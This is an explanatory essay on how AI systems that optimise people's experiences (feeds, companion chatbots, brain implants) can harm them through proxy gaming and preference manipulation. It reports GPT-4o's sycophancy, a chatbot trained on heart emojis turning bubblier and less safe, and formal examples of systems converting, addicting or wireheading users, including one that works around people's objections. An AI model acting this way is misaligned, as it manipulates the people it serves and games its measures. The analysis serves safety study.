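# Impact penalties and side-effect avoidance when AI optimises for human experiences

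## What does it mean for an AI system to optimise someone's experience?

An AI system optimises a person's experience when the number it is built to raise depends on how that person feels, or on what they do or report as a result. Examples include a video feed that learns to hold attention, a chatbot trained on users' approval, and a brain implant that adjusts its own current to keep a depressive state away. Much of what such systems do is harmless or welcome. But a system can raise the number either by giving the person something better or by changing the person so that the same thing scores higher, and some of those changes last. AI safety researchers have worked for about a decade on the related problem of how to stop a machine from damaging things its instructions don't mention. One of their main proposals is to subtract a penalty for impact from the machine's score. It is much less clear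 whether this approach would work for effects on people than for effects on objects such as furniture.

### Objective, reward, policy and horizon

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical score, and learns which actions bring higher scores. The score after each step is the reward. A policy, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it, is a mapping from states to actions: for every situation the agent may meet, it fixes what the agent does. The objective is the rule that turns a whole run of rewards into the single quantity that training pushes up. Usually it is a sum:

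$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

In a video feed, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, including the viewer's mood and tastes, whether or not the system can observe them. The action $a_t$ is the next clip, and the reward $R$ might be the number of seconds watched. The formula adds up the reward over $H$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that could happen under policy $\pi$. Training searches for the policy that maximises this average. The formula counts a second of viewing the same way whether it came from a better clip or from the viewer becoming easier to keep engaged.

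$H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that count. Many systems have no fixed end, so their designers multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between zero and one. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away has about a thousandth of its full weight, and when $\gamma$ is 0.99, it has about nine tenths. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with $\gamma$ near zero short-sighted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how the horizon changes behaviour using the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later. The best policy always serves clickbait if the horizon is one step, but stops doing so if the horizon is longer.

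These terms apply even if a company doesn't use reinforcement learning. If it runs two versions of a feed side by side and keeps the one that people watch for longer, it is choosing between policies by their reward. *NEXT* (2026) reports a live test of this kind, which ran for several weeks on a short-video platform with roughly 100 million users. The new recommender raised watch time by 0.53%, which the paper lists under "User Satisfaction", and negative feedback did not worsen significantly.

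### Three things a system might aim at

An AI system that optimises someone's experience could target how pleasant, calm or painful each moment feels, how the person later judges the experience, or how well their life goes as a whole. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give everyday examples of the split in *Position*, which argues that chatbot makers should offer a mode built for long-term well-being. A woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, an athlete may suffer in the gym and be proud of the record, and a smoker may enjoy the cigarette and despise the habit. They use the word well-being, the third target, loosely and not as a medical term. A conversation serves it to the degree that it helps someone cope and do well in life over the longer run. They admit that philosophers dispute what a good life consists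 in. Even someone who holds that only pleasure matters would want to count the pleasure of later years, so one good evening would be weak evidence of well-being.

Carroll and colleagues have formal counterparts for the first two targets, though theirs concern a person's evaluations, which cover more than feelings. A real-time reward scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment. A final reward scores the whole course of events by the person's evaluation at the end. People often understand an experience better afterwards, which is a reason to prefer the final reward, but the system may have influenced that later evaluation. In one of their examples, Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her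 health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, without guilt, and satisfied. Her later evaluation is favourable, although her health is presumably worse and she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

When a rater picks the better of two chatbot replies, they judge the experience only seconds afterwards, which is too soon to account for how the advice affects the person over the following month.

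### Systems that act on experience now

Recommender feeds are the oldest large example of AI systems optimising people's experiences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the clips never run out and each one replays until the viewer scrolls on. The recommender chooses from millions of clips, partly using a profile of the viewer's tastes inferred from past engagement. The platform makes its money from advertisements in the feed, so total engagement is its central business metric.

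European regulators now object to this design itself. On 6 November 2026 they published a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reported that one remedy the regulators suggested was to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok can still contest the finding.

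Some platforms have begun to ask users how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) tested a ranking model that learns from satisfaction questionnaires on 5.1% of a short-video platform's main traffic, and found that both stated satisfaction and watch time rose. The paper describes this as sustained value to users, but the test lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether the gains last.

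Chatbots learn from approval more directly. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate replies and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, so the company rolled it back. OpenAI suspected that several changes, including the thumbs signal, had together caused the problem. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

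AI companions are chatbots that a company offers as a friend or partner. xAI added animated companion characters to its Grok app in July 2025. With a companion, the product is the feeling of being liked, which a general assistant gives users alongside help with a task. The two are hard to separate in practice. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when a general assistant was overly affirming, and again when it became cold.

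Brain stimulators act on mood directly, without showing the person any content. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. In most systems, a doctor chooses the settings and the device stimulates continuously. A closed-loop device reads brain activity and adjusts the stimulation in response. The review *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes an early study of one patient with treatment-resistant depression. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the patient's amygdala that tracked the severity of symptoms, and the implant stimulated a different brain region whenever the pattern appeared.

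On 24 November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University unveiled a system of this type called DeepAxtiv. One part converts brain activity into measures of depressive symptoms. Another chooses the stimulation by predicting the brain's response and working backwards to the settings, according to IT之家's *浙江大学团队用脑机接口治疗难治性抑郁症*. The team says that all six of its patients responded and five went into remission. As Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out, there was no control group and there is no published paper, so it is not yet known how much of the improvement came from the stimulation. Better evidence may come from a trial with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes its design, which includes a blinded comparison between stimulation that follows the patient's own brain signal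 and stimulation on a fixed schedule.

These implants treat people for whom several drugs have not worked, and nothing suggests that they are harming anyone in the way feeds may be. They are included here because, like the feed and the chatbot, they rely on an experience proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for how an experience is or how good it is for the person. The proxy is seconds watched for the feed, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the chatbot, and a rhythm in the amygdala for the implant, and none of these measures how the person's life is going.

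### The vase and the person

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives everything else a weight of zero, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs a large loss elsewhere. A side effect, in this sense, is a change the system causes that its objective neither requires nor gives any weight.

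A robot that breaks a vase on its way to a goal gains nothing from the breakage, and would leave the vase alone if it were on a shelf. A system that optimises someone's experience can't avoid the person in this way, because the person is both its target and what it may damage. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories at each step. Bob initially hates conspiracy theories, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted, so the system achieves its goal by harming him.

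The robot's penalty can be small, because it only has to outweigh the seconds saved by going straight through. In Bob's case, the penalty has to outweigh the main source of reward, which grows with every step of the horizon.

Optimising someone's experience also has ordinary side effects. If a viewer loses sleep to a feed or neglects a friend, the system's reward may not change. But changing the person is often the purpose of a service. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which would be useless if they left their users unchanged. In the box-moving example, by contrast, changing the vase is not part of the robot's purpose.

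### Changes that a person cannot undo

A change is irreversible if the person cannot return to the earlier state, or could do so only through a sacrifice they cannot bear. Bob's conversion is reversible, because in the example he returns to his old self as soon as the system does nothing. Similarly, one DeepAxtiv patient's symptoms changed markedly when her doctors switched the current off and eased when they switched it back on. Carroll and colleagues also define a class of models in which one action moves the person to a new way of evaluating things and no action leads back. They prove that if the new outlook yields a higher average reward, a real-time objective with a long enough horizon will always favour the change.

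Death and serious injury are the clearest harms. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, counts at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. These links do not establish that the conversations caused the deaths. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says its newer models are much less sycophantic.

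Lasting dependence is different because people can usually recover from it, and the question is how difficult recovery is. *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports another provisional finding, made by the European Commission in July 2026, that autoplay and endless scrolling on the two platforms contribute to compulsive use. Meta disputes this. The finding concerns only compulsive use, which falls some way short of dependence that a person can never overcome.

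People can also lose abilities and relationships. Someone who hands every hard decision to an assistant may stop being able to make them, and a friend who has waited years for an apology may no longer want one. Evidence for the loss of relationships is indirect so far. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* summarises experiments with 2,405 participants in which a single exchange with a flattering model cut people's willingness to apologise or repair a conflict by up to 28%. The experiments measured willingness soon after the exchange, and a temporary reluctance to apologise need not end a friendship.

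The kind of side effect that causes the most trouble in theory is a change in a person's values that leads them to endorse the change. Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. This is sensible when the side effect is a broken vase, but it fails when the side effect is a change in what people like. A dependent person may at least want to be free and ask for help. A person whose values have changed has no reason to try to reverse the change, even where that is possible, and will tell anyone who asks that they are content.

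Someone who gives up a feed after eight years may still have their health, friends and judgement, but they cannot get the eight years back. No one can get any hour back, even one well spent, so the passing of time alone cannot count as damage. It counts as damage when the person would have spent the time differently. If the system has also changed what they want, whether it counts as damage can depend on whether we use their preferences from before or after the change.

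## How can pursuing good experiences harm the people who have them?

Standard reinforcement learning scores everything that happens by one fixed rule, so it cannot describe someone whose judgement of events changes over time. Carroll and colleagues extended it to cover this case, and their model separates several kinds of harm that are otherwise easy to confuse.

### A model in which the person can change

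The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Carroll and colleagues call their version a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds the person's cognitive state, written $\theta$, which covers anything about them that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. An action now moves both the outside world and the person, with probabilities given by

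$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A reward function in this model also covers situations the person isn't in. Bob hates conspiracy theories and doesn't want the system to show them to him even if he comes to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would want the system to show them to him even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the designer has to choose which one to use at each step.

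Real-time reward makes that choice as follows:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Training still maximises the average of this total. The only change from the ordinary objective is the subscript on $R$, where $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$, so the person scores each step as they are at that step. This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems to be the right one to judge it. A feed trained by reinforcement learning roughly optimises this objective by default, because a click at step $t$ comes from the viewer in state $\theta_t$.

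Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total is zero after two exposures, 100 after three and 800 after ten. From the third exposure on, exposing Bob scores higher than doing nothing. The objective counts his later scores even though the system's own actions changed the person giving them.

A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and argue that, if the numbers are right, the believer gains more than the old Bob loses, so converting him is best. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes 100 points from one version of Bob are worth the same as 100 points from another, which philosophers and economists dispute. Having the old Bob object more strongly to years as a believer wouldn't solve the problem, because the believer could raise his scores in return, and the two would keep responding to each other this way without end.

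Another of their examples poses a harder problem for anyone who wants to forbid such changes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. After exercising, she feels energised and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has the same structure as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to Bob's conversion. So the mathematics of the example doesn't determine which change is a corruption and which is a help.

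### When does changing the person pay?

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The change counts even if it is an accidental by-product and the system neither represents the person nor plans to change them.

Their theorem about one-way changes gives conditions under which real-time reward creates such an incentive. The model must be finite and deterministic. The person has exactly two cognitive states and starts in the first. Some action within the system's reach moves them to the second, and no action moves them back. Over an unlimited future, the system must be able to earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it could by leaving the person as they are. When these conditions hold, every optimal policy makes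 the change if the horizon is long enough.

Getting the person to change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward, whereas the gain afterwards grows with every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings one extra point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. A system that plans far enough ahead will therefore favour even a very unpleasant change, provided that the person yields slightly more reward afterwards.

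The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the system leaves him alone. His result comes from adding up his scores directly. The theorem doesn't cover real people either, since they have more than two states of mind and respond unpredictably. It also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether today's recommenders have learned harmful long-term strategies of this kind. But the theorem does show that a designer can't rule them out by having good intentions or by never telling the system to change anyone.

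### Making a person easier to please

When an AI is optimising the scores people give their experiences, the simplest way for it to gain by changing someone is to make them give everything higher scores. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a more general version of this worry, in which recommender systems have an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

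One of Carroll and colleagues' examples isolates this effect. A person in their original state gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In the influenced state, they give 25 points when the system does nothing and 20 when it influences them again. Both versions would rather the system did nothing, but the influenced version scores everything 20 points higher, and the person stays in that state only as long as the influence continues. Over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total of 50 points, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping for the last step gives 185. A system that maximises total points will therefore influence the person against the wishes of both versions.

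The example is troubling because the person never wanted the change, before or after it, whereas Bob approved of his once he was a believer. Being easy to please isn't a harm in itself, and many people try to become more content with what they have.

In practice a company may not notice that this has happened. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the feedback loop in which recommenders operate. What the system shows affects what users do, and their behaviour becomes the next round of training data. If a feed has made a viewer less choosy, the new data will show a viewer who likes what the feed provides, and the company will assume the viewer already had that taste.

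### Wanting that outlasts liking

A system can also become harder to stop using without becoming more enjoyable. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, so a platform can treat a return visit as a sign that the last visit was good.

Some patients' desires don't match how much they enjoy what they want. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, mainly for Parkinson's disease. In some people these drugs cause compulsions. *True vignettes*, a collection of clinical stories, describes a woman on such a drug who went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines fascinating. She bought a second to avoid carrying the first up and down the stairs, then one for her son, then a small handheld one. She still looks at them whenever she goes to a department store, and she considers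 the interest bizarre. A patient in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* did get some pleasure from her compulsion. She found the release exciting, but each time it left her unsatisfied and wanting more.

These effects show that a person can persistently pursue something while judging it silly or finding it unsatisfying. A system that learned only from the woman's behaviour in shops would have inferred that she loves vacuum cleaners and shown her more of them. But the effects were caused by a drug, mostly in people who were already ill, so they don't show that a feed or a chatbot can do the same.

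*Functional Misalignment* gives a reason to expect that systems that learn to predict behaviour will tend to become good at triggering quick, automatic reactions. These reactions are easier to predict than considered preferences, especially when people face too much information. If repeated triggering strengthens the urge to react, behaviour becomes even more predictable, and the system has no check on whether the person enjoys it.

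### Displacing other pleasures, and the cost of leaving

An evening with a companion chatbot may replace an evening with a friend, but the system's score includes only the time with the chatbot. A system may also change what people are able to enjoy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast, stimulating clips. The paper suggests, without measurements, that over time this may shorten attention spans and make people less inclined to take up longer material. If this happens, viewers lose evenings they might have spent reading a novel, and they also enjoy novels less than they used to, even after they delete the app.

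An AI can change what someone likes by blocking the alternative, without making the new option more appealing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a robot and a human work together. The human comes to enjoy whichever job they do, but at first likes only delivering finished dishes. Each dish needs three onions, so a human who liked handling onions would have three satisfying moments per dish instead of one. A robot that maximised the human's real-time reward could stand in front of the plates until the human gave up and started on the onions.

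Every loss of this kind also makes the system harder to leave. A person who leaves gives up the difference between life with the system and life without it. That difference grows when the system improves, but it grows just as much when everything else gets worse, so you can't tell the two apart by measuring only whether users stay.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, makes a similar argument about whole societies. One reason he gives for why people might not switch off AI systems that pursue the wrong goals is that society may come to depend on them too heavily to function without them. He compares this to the spread of farming, which arguably made human life worse but was hard to reverse, partly because people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. He also argues that the harm may be ambiguous for a long time, since people really are better off at first. Both reasons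 seem to apply to individuals too, though a person, unlike a society, can often get help from outsiders who don't share the dependence, such as friends or a doctor.

### Thirty days with an AI assistant

An invented example puts numbers on these effects. For thirty days, a woman has no AI, a supportive assistant or a captivating one. The supportive assistant helps with what she is doing and leaves her to get on with her evening. The captivating one is wonderful company, but a single day with it makes her permanently dependent. The table shows her daily enjoyment, which the example assumes the system can measure perfectly.

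| Her state | No AI | Supportive assistant | Captivating assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual self | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Dependent | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Thirty days without AI total 150, and thirty days of support total 180. Captivation gives 8 on the first day and 7 on each of the other 29, for a total of 211. A system that maximises her total enjoyment will therefore make her dependent, and will do so on the first day because each day of delay lowers the total by one point.

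The example meets every condition of the theorem. She has two cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, she can't return, and in the long run 7 a day beats 6. But a system that planned only one day ahead would also choose captivation, since 8 is more than 6.

The system earns its score by converting Bob, whereas her dependence lowers the score because she enjoys all three options less, including the captivating one. Thirty captivating days would give 240 if they left her unchanged, so her dependence takes 29 points off the total. The system still chooses them because 211 is more than 180. In this respect she is more like the vase in the robot's path than like Bob, because the damage adds nothing to the score but avoiding it would leave the system with a lower one.

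That would change if she could quit and the system scored nothing once she had gone. If she gave up the captivating assistant, her usual self would fall from 8 to 5 points a day, a loss of 3, while her dependent self would fall from 7 to 2, a loss of 5. Having more to lose would make her less likely to quit when dependent, so a system could raise its expected score by making her dependent.

A company can overestimate how much a captivating assistant benefits a user if it measures the benefit after she has become dependent. Suppose her days are then 5 points better with the assistant than without it, whereas a supportive assistant would add only 1 point to the days of her usual self. If 3 of those 5 points come from her enjoying life without AI less than she used to, her days are only 2 points better than they were before she used the captivating assistant.

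Someone who thinks that only enjoyment matters may still prefer the captivating month, and on these numbers they would be right. But an outage could erase that advantage. Suppose she has no AI on eight of the last 29 days. Her total drops to 171 under captivation but only to 172 under support, because her usual self can have a good day without an assistant. Eight days offline in a month is a lot, but companies also withdraw products permanently.

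On reflection, her usual self values a captivating day at only 2. She knows she would enjoy it at 8, but she doesn't think much of a day spent that way. By her judgement, thirty captivating days are worth 60, while thirty supportive days are worth 180 if she values them at what they feel like. The system has produced 211 points of enjoyment, but it has given her a month that she would have rated at a third of the alternative, and by the end of that month she has changed from the person who made that judgement.

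### Stimulating pleasure directly

The most extreme way to pursue good experiences bypasses the assistant and the content and acts directly on the brain's reward system. AI safety researchers call this wireheading. AISafety.info, an introductory website about the field, defines it as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly, without achieving the agent's goals in the world. The term often refers to an AI system that tampers with its own reward, but here the agent is a human.

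The word comes from experiments on rats. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief electrical pulses in the brain when he noticed that it kept going back to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then reported on rats that could deliver the pulses themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, these rats kept pressing a lever that brought them nothing except stimulation of the septal area. In Olds's account, reproduced in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the first rat pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current, it pressed a few more times and went to sleep.

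In later experiments, stimulating a bundle of nerve fibres called the medial forebrain bundle produced much stronger effects. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure electric shocks to their feet to reach the lever. With unlimited access, they may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. AISafety.info says some rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst, but it names no experiment in which this happened.

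At least one person has behaved in a similar way. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she could adjust the current herself. The psychology blog Mind Hacks quotes the case report at length in *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation.

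The argument about AI starts from these cases. Suppose someone gives a powerful system the goal "make humans happy". A drug or an electrode would achieve this at once for nearly everyone, whereas friendship, meaningful work and good health make people happy slowly and unreliably, and are hard to supply. The goal assigns no value to what people would lose by the faster method, so the system has no reason to avoid it. In AISafety.info's version of the thought experiment, the system ends up pumping people full of heroin.

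Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, make the more general point that a future in which happiness greatly outweighs suffering can still be bad. They cite a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. Most people find this repulsive because it has no variety or growth. But as AISafety.info notes, some pure hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter, and they may not see the scenario as an objection to their view.

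The experiments support this argument less directly than people often assume. They show that animals and at least one person will work very hard for stimulation, which is evidence that they want it but not that it feels wonderful. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* studied two patients and found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Portenoy's patient had frequent attacks of anxiety and ended up almost completely inactive, which suggests she wasn't happy. So a system that maximised felt pleasure might reject her electrode and look for something better, whereas one that maximised lever presses or use of the device would have had no reason to change anything.

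### Would a capable system know better?

A natural objection is that people who ask for happiness don't mean heroin, and that a system capable of putting all of humanity on a heroin drip would surely know this.

The usual reply is that knowing what people meant is different from being trained to care about it. In Everitt and Hutter's formal description, an agent has a belief, which assigns probabilities to the outcomes of its actions, and a utility function, which scores those outcomes. It picks the policy with the highest expected score. Reading every book about human values would improve the agent's belief but leave its utility function unchanged. The agent would get better at predicting that people will object to the heroin, and if their objections threatened its score, it could use that knowledge to get round them.

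The strength of this objection depends on how the system is given its goal. Everitt and Hutter compare a powerful AI to the genie of fairy tales, who grants wishes too literally. That comparison fits a system that takes the words of an instruction as its utility function better than it fits current chatbots, which developers train to follow instructions as people intend them. The objection seems right about these chatbots, because their training rewarded them partly for understanding requests. If a user asks one to cheer someone up, it will most likely suggest a walk or a phone call.

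It helps much less when enjoyment is the training signal itself. Training adjusts a feed to increase watch time, without any written instruction that the feed could interpret charitably. The same would be true of the system in the thirty-day example. Even if it predicted perfectly that the woman's usual self would value a captivating day at 2, it would still choose captivation, because the total it maximises doesn't include that value. Its designers could add her considered judgement to the objective, but they would first have to find a way to measure it, whereas they can easily ask her each evening how much she enjoyed the day.

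## Why do measures of experience fail as targets?

A company can't measure a person's enjoyment directly, so it has to use a signal such as time spent, clicks, ratings or heart rate as an experience proxy. Many of these signals track how people feel as long as no system is being trained to raise them. Once a developer trains a system to raise one, training favours anything that raises it, whether or not the experience improves. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

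### What the common proxies record

Time spent on a feed doesn't show why someone stayed. A viewer may watch for an hour because the clips are good, because each one stops just before its ending, or because they are too tired to get up. A feed can therefore increase time spent by removing the places where people would naturally stop.

For a chatbot, the equivalent is whether the user sends another message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta used was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, which it took to indicate engaging and satisfactory content. But people also write again to correct a mistake or to ask for something the last reply left out, so a chatbot could raise this signal by splitting its answer across several replies.

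A thumbs-up or a heart records approval of a single reply, and only from the few people who give one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emoji on Meta's AI assistant. Users gave it to about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would earn a heart, then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone also became bubblier, and it did worse on the researchers' separate scores for helpfulness and safety. When they pushed the training too far, the chatbot began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because goodbyes tended to earn hearts.

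Han and colleagues chose hearts because, among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. They treat this as a link to long-term satisfaction, but returning is also only a proxy for it, since dependent users return too.

Momentary mood reports get closer to the experience itself because they don't rely on memory. People answer prompts on their phones several times a day about how they feel right now. The reports miss whatever happens between prompts, and anything the person values that isn't a feeling. A system that could predict the prompts might send its most cheering message just before each one, and a system that chose when to ask could learn to ask when people tend to be in a good mood, such as on Saturday mornings. Making the person easier to please would also raise the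 ratings.

Bodily signals such as heart rate, sweating and facial expression can be measured without asking people anything, and most are hard to fake. They show arousal more reliably than they show whether it is pleasant, since a heart races both on a rollercoaster and in a panic attack. A system could also change the signal without changing the feeling. A drug that slows the heart will lower a stress reading based on pulse even if the person is still worried. Brain signals may be more specific, but the same problem can arise. A rhythm that tracks a patient's depression under observation might stop tracking it once a device is used to suppress the rhythm.

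Later ratings of life satisfaction cover far more. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a standard questionnaire, asks people how far they agree with five statements, one of which is that their life is close to their ideal. The answers arrive slowly, and Anderson and colleagues point to evidence that people get used to changes, so a real gain or loss can fade from the score while it continues in the person's life. It is also possible to raise the rating without improving the person's life. Someone who gives up hope of a family or a career is closer to their ideal only because they have lowered it.

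### Living through an experience and remembering it

Even a person who answers every question honestly, and whose standards haven't changed, could report more than one number for the same episode. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which is how good or bad each moment feels, added up over the episode, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the episode seems afterwards.

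In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree. The experimenters varied the order and didn't tell the students that the trials would differ. The students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, which were still unpleasant.

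The students then chose which trial to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, so anyone trying to minimise pain should have picked the short one, but 22 of the 32 students picked the long one. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 did. The choice depended on whether the ending had brought relief. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 preferred the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

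Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a pattern they had found in earlier studies, in which people judge an episode mostly by its worst moment and its last. If $u_t$ is the discomfort at moment $t$, the two quantities are roughly

$$U_{\text{experienced}} = \sum_t u_t \qquad\qquad U_{\text{remembered}} \approx \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

In one of those studies, people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. They thought the series 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less bad than 2, 5, 8. The longer series is worse by the first formula, with a total of 19 against 15, but better by the second, with 6 against 8. Among colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, duration made no significant difference to how patients rated the procedure afterwards.

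A system scored on ratings given after a session could improve its score by adding a mildly unpleasant ending to a very unpleasant session. A system scored moment by moment would never do that, but it might steer someone away from a hard climb they would have been glad about for years. Carroll and colleagues' real-time and final rewards differ in the same way, and people's honest answers don't settle which one a designer should use.

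Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just done 60 seconds would stay in slowly warming water rather than take a dry towel. Yet they also imagine a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure solely to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree in advance, but most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one, and people usually respect a choice made from experience. They leave open which preference should count. Their evidence comes from young men and ninety seconds of cold water, and they don't claim that duration never matters. People may judge a month or a marriage by much more than its peak and its end.

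### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Each of these proxies covers part of what a person cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when raising that part fails to do good or does significant harm.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person's true utility, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, moving the proxy towards its highest possible value.

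Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one its objective includes, so the state would not be final.

That might be acceptable, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is ruinous. The condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When it doesn't hold, some incomplete proxies avoid this.

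Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

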